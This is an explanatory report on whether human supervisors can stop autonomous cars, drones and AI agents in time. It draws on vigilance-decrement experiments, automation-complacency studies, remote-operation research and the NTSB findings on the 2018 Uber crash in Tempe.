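# Can one human supervise each autonomous machine as fleets grow?

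## What a supervisor must do to stop a machine in time

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and AI software agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) act without a person directing each move. Companies and lawmakers often justify this by pointing to a person with stop authority, the power to halt a machine or overrule it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it can easily fail.

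Growing fleets make that safeguard harder to maintain. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). In February, when the fleet had 3,000 vehicles, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide. That is a supervision ratio (the number of machines for each human supervisor on duty) of about 1:43, or fewer cars per person if some of the fleet was parked. Keeping that ratio for 20,000 cars would take about 470 people on duty, while giving every car its own supervisor would take 20,000. If the cars ran around the clock and each person worked 40 hours a week, one supervisor per car would require more than 80,000 employees, and paying them would remove much of the commercial appeal of driverless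 cars.

### From the fault to the stop

Suppose a machine starts to do something dangerous. Before a person can prevent the harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. The supervisor notices that something is wrong.
2. The supervisor understands what it is.
3. The supervisor decides what to do.
4. The supervisor sends the command, by pedal, button or radio link.
5. The machine responds, which for a car means losing its speed.

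The stop succeeds only if the five steps together take less time than remains before harm:

notice + understand + decide + send + respond < time from the fault to the harm

Safety engineers have their own names for the right-hand side. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the time a system has to reach a safe state before a failure becomes critical. *The Safety Shell* (2023) uses an earlier deadline for automated cars, the last safe intervention time. For each future moment, the software predicts the risk if the car kept to its current path until then and switched to an emergency manoeuvre. The deadline is the latest moment at which that risk is still below a set threshold. The car's own response comes after this deadline, so a human supervisor would have to finish the first four steps before it.

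At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second. Suppose the driver is watching the road, takes 1.5 seconds to see a hazard and get a foot on the brake, and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 27 metres during the reaction and another 23 metres while braking (*v*²/2*a*, for speed *v* and deceleration *a*), so the stop takes about 50 metres and four seconds. If the driver glances away for five seconds just as the hazard appears, the car travels about 90 metres more before it stops. It would reach a hazard 50 metres away after 2.8 seconds, at full speed and with the driver still looking elsewhere, so better brakes would not help.

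An alarm can shorten the first step if it comes early enough. For *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), researchers tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program, by injecting faults and timing the gap between the first alert and the hazard. The average gap ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 seconds. Drivers take around 1.8 seconds to react to a visual warning, so the paper concludes that they generally have enough time. That conclusion is a little generous, because the car also needs time to respond. With the shortest average gap, a driver has 0.9 seconds left after reacting, and firm braking in that time slows the car by about 14 mph. The paper also warns drivers not to count on an alert in every scenario.

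Quick reactions help more with some faults than with others. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports simulations of attacks on a driver-assistance system in which the driver was the only defence, with 360 runs for each reaction time. When the attack corrupted the curve the car was meant to follow, a simulated driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. When it corrupted the car's estimate of distance, the figures were 53% and 42%.

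### Watching all the time or answering a call

Under continuous supervision, a person watches a machine all the time and must notice trouble unprompted. The person can't stop the machine in time without first noticing the problem, and people get worse at noticing the longer nothing happens. Under supervision on request, a person attends to a machine only when it or an alarm signals a need for help. One person can then cover many machines, but the weakness is that a machine that fails to detect its own error sends no request.

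The engineering body SAE International publishes the best-known scale of driving automation. Its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems into six levels, partly by this distinction.

| Level | Name | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human driver | Human driver |
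| 1 | Driver assistance | Human driver | Human driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

A human must therefore be ready to take over at Levels 1 to 3, but may stop watching only at Level 3. The levels assign duties, whether or not people perform them. In SAE International's example, a driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. The FIA, on behalf of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators must make the role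 of the "fallback user" clear.

At Level 3, the time condition compares the driver's takeover time with the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the system disengages. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the request came when the car was seven seconds from a collision ahead. At 40 mph, that would be 125 metres. Firm braking would take 23 metres, leaving the driver 5.7 seconds to look up, understand the scene and reach the pedal. The participants were distracted by a memory task, but each request came within a minute of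 the automation taking over. A driver an hour into an uneventful trip may do worse.

### Supervising from a distance

Most Level 4 vehicles have no driver on board, so any human help comes over a wireless link, in two main forms. In remote assistance, a person sends advice while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, divide the work of both the human and the driving software into three stages: sense, plan and act. They distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by the stage at which the vehicle uses the human's input, so the same equipment can be used for either. Suppose a car stops in front of a dark patch that its software cannot classify, and a remote worker turns a steering wheel as if to drive over the patch, to show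 that it is only a shadow. The worker is giving remote assistance if the software treats this as information and still does the driving, but is driving remotely if the signal goes straight to the steering and brakes.

Advice can still carry risk. When an assistant marks an area as clear, the software may disregard an object it had detected there. If that takes the car outside the conditions its makers designed it for, Shi and colleagues want the assistant to monitor it continuously, so supervision on request temporarily becomes continuous.

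The remote person does not usually make the emergency stop in either form of remote operation. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the sequence, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle begins a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop, and notifies the operator during it. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state, typically a standstill. By then the human's job is mostly to get the vehicle moving again. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) see this as a drawback of remote assistance, because the stop can disrupt traffic, whereas a remote driver could take over a moving vehicle. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving.

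A remote driver faces the full time condition, plus the delay of the link. Waymo, whose remote staff only give advice, reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. In an emergency stop, the delay would occur twice, once as the picture reached the driver and once as the command returned to the car. At 40 mph, the car would travel roughly 5 metres during those delays with a US centre and 9 metres with one abroad, far less than the 90 metres it would cover during a five-second glance. Even so, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Driving slowly restores some of the safety margin. Tesla told the senator's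 office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and at that speed the reaction and braking in the example above need only about 8 metres.

### When oversight is meaningful

A supervisor needs more than the theoretical ability to meet the deadline. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. To stop a machine, a supervisor therefore needs information, time, competence, working authority and a stop that makes things safer.

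A supervisor needs information about what the machine is doing and what an intervention would change. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases in which officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target, so they had little basis for using their formal authority.

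Lack of time can also remove the authority. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person who can override an output only for a split second may not manage to press the button at all. They leave competence out of their four conditions because they treat it as making those conditions easier to meet, but they doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective. They add that oversight becomes ineffective if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. On this account, the lapse comes from a defect in the job, which telling the supervisor to concentrate will not fix.

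A supervisor may have authority only on paper. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that do not work and workplaces that disregard the overseer's actions by default. A supervisor who must file a report after every override may also let doubtful outputs through. Gaube and colleagues warn that arrangements like these create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. People may sense this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. The study measured perceptions and does not show that a real choice would have prevented more crashes.

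The last requirement is easy to overlook, but it matters because stopping can itself cause harm. Stopping a factory robot is generally safe, but a car that halts on a railway crossing creates a new danger, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and by that measure the value of a stop command depends on the state it leaves the machine in. They also count slower work as oversight, such as developers tracking a system's errors over days or weeks and then redesigning or retraining it. That work can prevent later failures but is too slow to stop one already under way.

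### Three answers

One answer is to assign a human to each machine. Supporters argue that machines still meet situations their designers did not foresee, and that a person supervising only one machine knows its circumstances, can act at once and is clearly answerable for it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey makes a related argument that a car without a safety driver (a person on board whose job is to take over when the car errs) needs far more rigorous remote safeguards than a car with one.

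Another approach is to have a few people respond when machines ask for help. On this view, the machine should handle the driving, including emergencies, and people help most in unusual situations that require judgement and leave time for it. Waymo's remote staff work this way. They do not watch vehicles continuously, but respond to specific requests with advice that the car's software can use or reject.

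The third approach relies on the machine and the organisation that runs it for safety. Its supporters hold that harm often comes too fast for any person to prevent, so the machine must be able to detect trouble and reach a safe state unaided, while the organisation tests it, monitors it in service and corrects its faults. The rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 follow this approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment, and show that they drive at least as well as a competent human.

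## Experiments on watching automation for rare failures

If each machine has its own human supervisor, safety depends on that person noticing trouble unprompted. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although the operators were well trained and motivated, they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

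### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test, published in 1948, was deliberately dull. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step each second. About once every two minutes it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to report the jump. In the two-hour sessions, people reported about 84% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth.

Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. The drop of ten percentage points meant that misses rose from 16 to 26 in every hundred, mostly early in the watch. According to a review that the National Academies cite, performance in such tasks usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. Cutting a supervisor's unbroken watch from eight hours to two would therefore do little to improve detection.

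In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes several variations on the test. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another variation, people waited for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Mackworth also told some watchers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then. Knowing in advance when their attention would matter most did not improve their performance.

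### A worse eye or a more cautious one

A supervisor who starts to miss failures may be seeing them less clearly. Or the supervisor may see as well as before but want more evidence before reacting. Counting misses cannot separate the two, so psychologists also count false alarms, which are reports of a signal when there was none. Signal detection theory combines the false alarms with the hits (correct reports) into a measure of sensitivity, written d′:

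d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. A watcher with 84% hits and 2% false alarms therefore has a sensitivity of about 3. The criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting, is a separate quantity in the theory. The table shows some invented cases.

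| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Later, if only more cautious | 74% | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| Later, if seeing less clearly | 74% | 2% | 2.7 |
| Later, if looking away 12% of the time | 74% | 1.8% | 2.7 |

A more cautious watcher makes fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, with no change in sensitivity. Looking away also reduces both, but the results are almost indistinguishable from those of a watcher who sees less clearly.

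For decades, most researchers thought caution explained most of the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, quotes a 1977 review which found that watchers consistently adopted a stricter criterion over time, while a loss of sensitivity was unlikely in typical tasks. See and colleagues challenged this view in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the large majority of them. The average fall was 0.73 on a standardised scale, but a few very large effects raised the average, and the median was 0.55.

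The size of the fall depended on a combination of three task features: whether the watcher had to remember what normal looked like, how many events appeared per minute, including harmless ones, and whether the watcher was judging a physical quality such as brightness or reading symbols such as digits. A watcher can tell that one of two lights is dimmer by looking at both. If both lights dim together, the watcher has to compare them with a memory, as a safety driver must to notice that a car is braking slightly later than usual. For physical qualities judged from memory, the predicted fall rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. For symbols judged without memory, it rose to about 0.5. In the remaining combinations, a faster pace made the fall slightly smaller.

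Later work has weakened the case for a real loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that many watchers make almost no false alarms. A rate close to zero cannot fall much further, so when watchers grow more cautious only their hits decline, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group they included the names of other animals, which led to more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and to these other animals, the shift towards caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

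In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method, varying the strength of the signal, and found evidence of lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses of attention. When other researchers applied the method to a larger data set, lapses accounted for what had looked like lower sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* still maintains that sensitivity sometimes falls, but the evidence for caution and lapses is now stronger.

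The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clearer display helps someone who can't make out the signal, but does little for someone looking elsewhere. Someone who sees the problem and hesitates needs to know that they won't be penalized for an unnecessary stop.

### When the machine is usually right

Mackworth's watchers worked without automation. A person supervising automation may check it less because it normally does the job correctly. Researchers call this automation complacency.

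In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a simplified flight simulation to test how well people notice automation failures. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel tanks by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges. When the automation failed to deal with an engine fault, participants were supposed to notice and correct it. For some participants, the automation handled a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

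People whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33%. When watching the gauges was the participants' only task, the difference disappeared and nearly everyone did well. Complacency in this experiment therefore came partly from how people divided their attention among three tasks, with less going to the one that seemed to be running well without them. A safety driver officially has only one task but may add another, as the operator of an Uber test car did before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

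These failures were still more frequent than those of a modern self-driving car. The experiment presented 16 faults every ten minutes, so even the more reliable automation left two for the human to catch. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail just once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the participants who had all three tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it if it came near the end of the session than near the beginning.

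This table illustrates what happens as a car becomes more reliable, assuming a person supervises it for 1,500 hours a year. The shares of errors missed are invented, but they rise with reliability, as the experiments suggest they might.

| Average time between dangerous errors | Errors a year | Share the supervisor misses | Missed errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| 20 hours | 75 | 30% | about 23 |
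| 1,000 hours | 1.5 | 50% | about 0.8 |

In the first row the supervisor practises catching errors about three times a week. In the last row the average wait between errors is eight months, and errors are some 30,000 times rarer than the jumps of Mackworth's clock. The public is much safer in the last row than in the first because the car makes so few errors, even though the supervisor has become a poor safeguard. In the middle row the car's errors have halved, but the supervisor's attention has fallen faster, so more errors get through than before. Complacency therefore does most harm when a machine is good enough to be trusted but still needs its supervisor fairly often. Once the machine has improved more than tenfold from the first row, fewer errors get through than in that row, even if the supervisor misses every one.

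When automation makes fewer errors, the people watching it also get less practice at spotting them. In several experiments that the National Academies describe, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals then appeared.

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, summarise why she expected this to go badly. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something on which very little happens. Operators who do notice a failure must take over with manual skills that have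 faded through lack of use. They must also work out what to do in an unusual situation, which takes judgement built through long experience of running the system in ordinary conditions.

An alarm would solve only part of this problem. It can alert the operator, but the operator still needs the skill to take over, and somebody has to notice if the alarm itself fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

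In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) extend the argument to AI systems that read medical scans or look for faults in industrial plants. They expect the people checking these systems to disengage further as the systems become more reliable, and to be least prepared when an error occurs. Adding a second supervisor may help less than it seems to, because each supervisor can assume that the other, or the AI, will catch the problem. Sharpe and colleagues note that researchers have barely begun to study this in teams.

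### Two hours with four drones

Most of these experiments used a single display. A supervisor with several machines has more to do, which might help them stay attentive. Wohleber and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours.

The drones flew themselves and sent back images for the student to check. In some images, the student had to count green diamonds among other shapes. In others, the automation had marked certain tanks as enemies, and the student had to decide whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their proportions and gun barrels. The automation recommended an answer for every image, and it was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Smaller jobs, such as answering messages, brought the total to about two tasks a minute.

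Accuracy on the diamonds held up fairly well in the second hour, but accuracy on the tanks declined, most of all among the students with the less reliable automation. Their accuracy was fairly steady for 45 minutes, then fell for an hour to about two standard deviations below its starting level. It recovered completely in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see on the map that the drones were about to finish.

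Complacency doesn't explain this pattern, because the students accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations about tanks as time passed, even when those recommendations were usually good. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that evaluating the advice had become an extra task, which tired students stopped doing.

Average distress did not increase over the two hours, but students who reported more distress let more images expire unopened. They were also less accurate on the tanks with the less reliable automation, though if anything more accurate with the more reliable automation. The students rated their distress after the session, so doing badly may have caused it. Personality tests did not predict who would do well.

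The experiment applies to supervision on request as well as to continuous supervision, because each image was in effect a request from a machine that the students had 20 or 30 seconds to answer. They did not have to work out for themselves when a drone needed a response, yet they left more requests unanswered after the first 45 minutes. Trained drone crews might do better than these students, but a working shift is also much longer than the two-hour experiment.

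### Why attention fades

According to one group of theories, performance declines during a watch because watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. The decline is often steeper when the signals are harder to tell apart, and lack of sleep makes it worse, which supports this view. Rival theories attribute the decline to boredom, because the task demands too little to hold people's attention. People do report more wandering thoughts as a watch goes on. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues cite experiments in which making the task more engaging or more varied improved performance, which is hard to explain if effort causes the decline.

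Both could be right about different tasks. In one experiment, performance fell under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. Later work has not always reproduced that result, so a designer can't simply look up the right amount of work to give a supervisor.

In other theories, the resource stays constant, but people stop directing it at the task. According to the resource-control account, mind-wandering is the mind's default state, and the control that holds it back weakens with time. Under the opportunity-cost account, people weigh, often without noticing, what else they could be doing. Sudden recoveries fit these theories well. Mackworth's watchers improved as soon as the telephone message came, and the drone supervisors improved when they knew they were nearly finished, so neither group had run out of the ability to pay attention. Defenders of depletion can answer that the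 brain reserves some energy for moments that seem worth it, but there is little evidence for this.

A simpler explanation for growing caution may be that people tend to begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this idea. The adjustment is sensible because most odd-looking events are harmless when failures are rare, but it makes the supervisor slower to believe that a real failure is happening.

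*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain all of this and that several causes often operate together. Sharpe and colleagues argue that biology may limit how long anyone can watch well, though they admit that the evidence does not settle the matter. They cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Even experienced meditators, who train their attention deliberately, eventually decline on objective tests.

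### From the laboratory to the road

Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of experiments that force people to watch something tedious and meaningless. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of real work, in which people's sensitivity to signs of cancer in mammograms did not fall over time. This may be partly because missing a cancer has serious consequences, while missing a clock jump has none. Mammogram readers also have a new image to search each time, whereas someone watching a self-driving car may have nothing to do for hours.

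Cabrall and colleagues tested how closely driving resembles the classic laboratory vigilance task. They listed 18 features of that task from the most-cited papers on vigilance, such as a lone watcher, rare and unpredictable signals, a long duration and no feedback. They then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving vigilance for these features. Tasks that were part of driving, such as keeping to a lane, shared 36% of the features on average. Tasks that experimenters had added, such as pressing a button at the sound of a tone, shared 64%. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the well-known laboratory finding on vigilance overlaps little with what drivers do.

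That conclusion depends heavily on missing information. The publications on the driving tasks gave no information about 46% of the features, compared with 13% for the added tasks. Among the reported features, the driving tasks matched the classic ones on about two-thirds, and the added tasks on about three-quarters. The real difference could therefore be small, or as large as Cabrall and colleagues suggest.

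The people in their comparison were also mostly driving. When the publications specified what a driver had to notice, it was usually the car straying from its lane or its speed, which the driver then corrected. Automation takes over that work, so a person supervising a self-driving car makes fewer corrections and gets less feedback on their own performance, which makes the job more like watching Mackworth's clock. Real roads do have other traffic to look at, while just under half of the simulator tasks included any. Hemmerich and colleagues report that studies of automated driving, including realistic ones, have consistently found that drivers get worse at detecting critical events over time.

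As for Hancock's point that experimenters impose the watch on their subjects, employers do the same to safety drivers.

### What helps a watcher

Breaks have the longest record of success in experiments. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. But a car in traffic still needs a supervisor during the break. If people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, a fleet of 20,000 cars with one watcher each would need 40,000 people on duty.

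Rotation could reduce that cost by giving people other useful work between watches. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies of 18 kinds of countermeasure and rated changes of task, sleep and breaks among the most sustainable. Prendez calls a countermeasure sustainable if its benefit can continue after outside support ends, so the rating doesn't show that rotation prevents accidents. Sharpe and colleagues also point out that there are no agreed limits on how long anyone should monitor without a pause, which leaves employers with little guidance on when to rotate people.

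Giving the watcher something active to do can also help. In a drone simulation by Parsons and colleagues in 2007, the decline disappeared when people who spotted a threat could destroy it themselves with the mouse. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that handing an automated task back to people for ten minutes made them better at monitoring the automation afterwards. A safety driver could drive part of each shift by hand, which would also preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried about. The extra task has to be part of the job, though, because a podcast or a telephone may relieve boredom but takes attention away from the road.

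Another approach is to insert test signals so that the watcher sees failures more often than the machine produces them. In one laboratory experiment that varied the share of signals from 2% to 36%, people made more correct detections when signals were more common, but also raised more false alarms. A false alarm means only a second look for someone inspecting recorded images, but it could make someone supervising a moving car brake hard for no reason. Staging a convincing failure on a public road would also be dangerous. Test signals therefore suit simulators and remote control rooms better than cars.

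Gaze monitoring deals with lapses by warning people who look away. In Prendez's driving-simulator study, how much drivers looked at a virtual meeting was the main physiological predictor of how they responded when they had to take over. This supports using cameras to detect distraction, but the study did not test whether a gaze alarm would have kept drivers ready. A camera also can't detect whether a person facing the road is thinking about it.

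The same study found that drivers responded significantly faster to a takeover warning that sounded like an emergency than to one that sounded planned. Such a warning helps only if the machine detects the problem. According to Sharpe and colleagues, stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil can reduce the decline considerably but do not eliminate it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulators. Breaks have the best support there, and active tasks have some, but researchers have rarely tested either on people supervising autonomous machines through ordinary shifts. The evidence for rotation, test signals and gaze alarms in that job is even weaker. Sharpe and colleagues say rotation and operator monitoring still need trials, but those trials would also take place in simulated workplaces.

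## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it. Because Herzberg died, there is a detailed record of what had been an ordinary shift watching a self-driving car.

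The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data, a log of the software's decisions and video of Vasquez. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The table combines the software's log with the video. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

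| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects her; classed as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects an unknown object; assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
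| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
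| 0.2 | 41 | Delay ends; alert sounds and gentle slowing begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its type, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each reclassification erased the record of her movement. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

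Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that the software would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. In an emergency, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. The system treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking that was harder than 7 metres per second squared or built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

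Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at once but kept to its limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, which would have cut the impact speed to below 25 mph.

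### How long Vasquez had been watching

Accounts differ on how long Vasquez had been at work, partly because they count from different starting points. Her shift began at 7:30 p.m., almost two and a half hours before the crash. She had been driving or supervising the car for about 45 minutes, including time inside Uber's depot, and had spent 39 minutes on public roads. The NTSB's summary gives 19 minutes, which is the time since she had last switched on the driving system.

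The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five.

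A decline in vigilance during the trip does not explain this well. Vasquez put her phone in the console before setting off, and her longest glance came only about 15 minutes after she reached the public road. If experience with the automation made her less watchful, most of that effect probably built up over earlier shifts.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had alerted her when it first detected Herzberg and she had responded as quickly, the car would still have been about 50 metres away, and it needed only about 21 metres to stop under full braking. But the software had no basis at that point for classifying the object as a hazard, and alerting her to every such object would have produced constant false alarms. By the time it detected the hazard, a three-second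 response was too slow. Supervision on request could not have worked here, so Herzberg's safety depended on someone watching the road without being prompted.

### How one person became the last safeguard

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's modifications switched both off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

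Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian system only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But a physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

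Uber had also halved the crew in the autumn of 2017. Before then, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. In *Death By Uber 1*, Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has served as an expert witness, adds that the person at the wheel called out obstacles and signs while the other confirmed on the laptop that the car had detected them. This gave both people an active task and directly tested what the car could detect.

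Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet that one person could operate, and told the NTSB that single-person crews let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had begun her training as the second crew member and switched to working alone on October 25, 2017. She then had to look away from the road at least occasionally to record events, and nobody else was in the car to spot a hazard or remind her to watch.

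Green, drawing on WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), reports that some employees objected to lone operators, fearing they would become bored and distracted, and proposed random checks of the camera that faced them. A few days before the crash, at least one supervisor urged Uber to restore the second person because cars with a lone operator often came back damaged.

No experiment shows how much safer the second person made the car. The damaged cars are suggestive, but Uber was expanding its testing, and more driving would also produce more damage. The second crew member also spent part of the time looking at a laptop. Even so, a colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to an operator repeatedly looking down. That matters more in this case than whether a second person would have spotted Herzberg in the final seconds. Putting a second person in each car would be expensive, since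 Uber already employed 254 operators in Tempe to cover shifts on 40 cars with one person in each.

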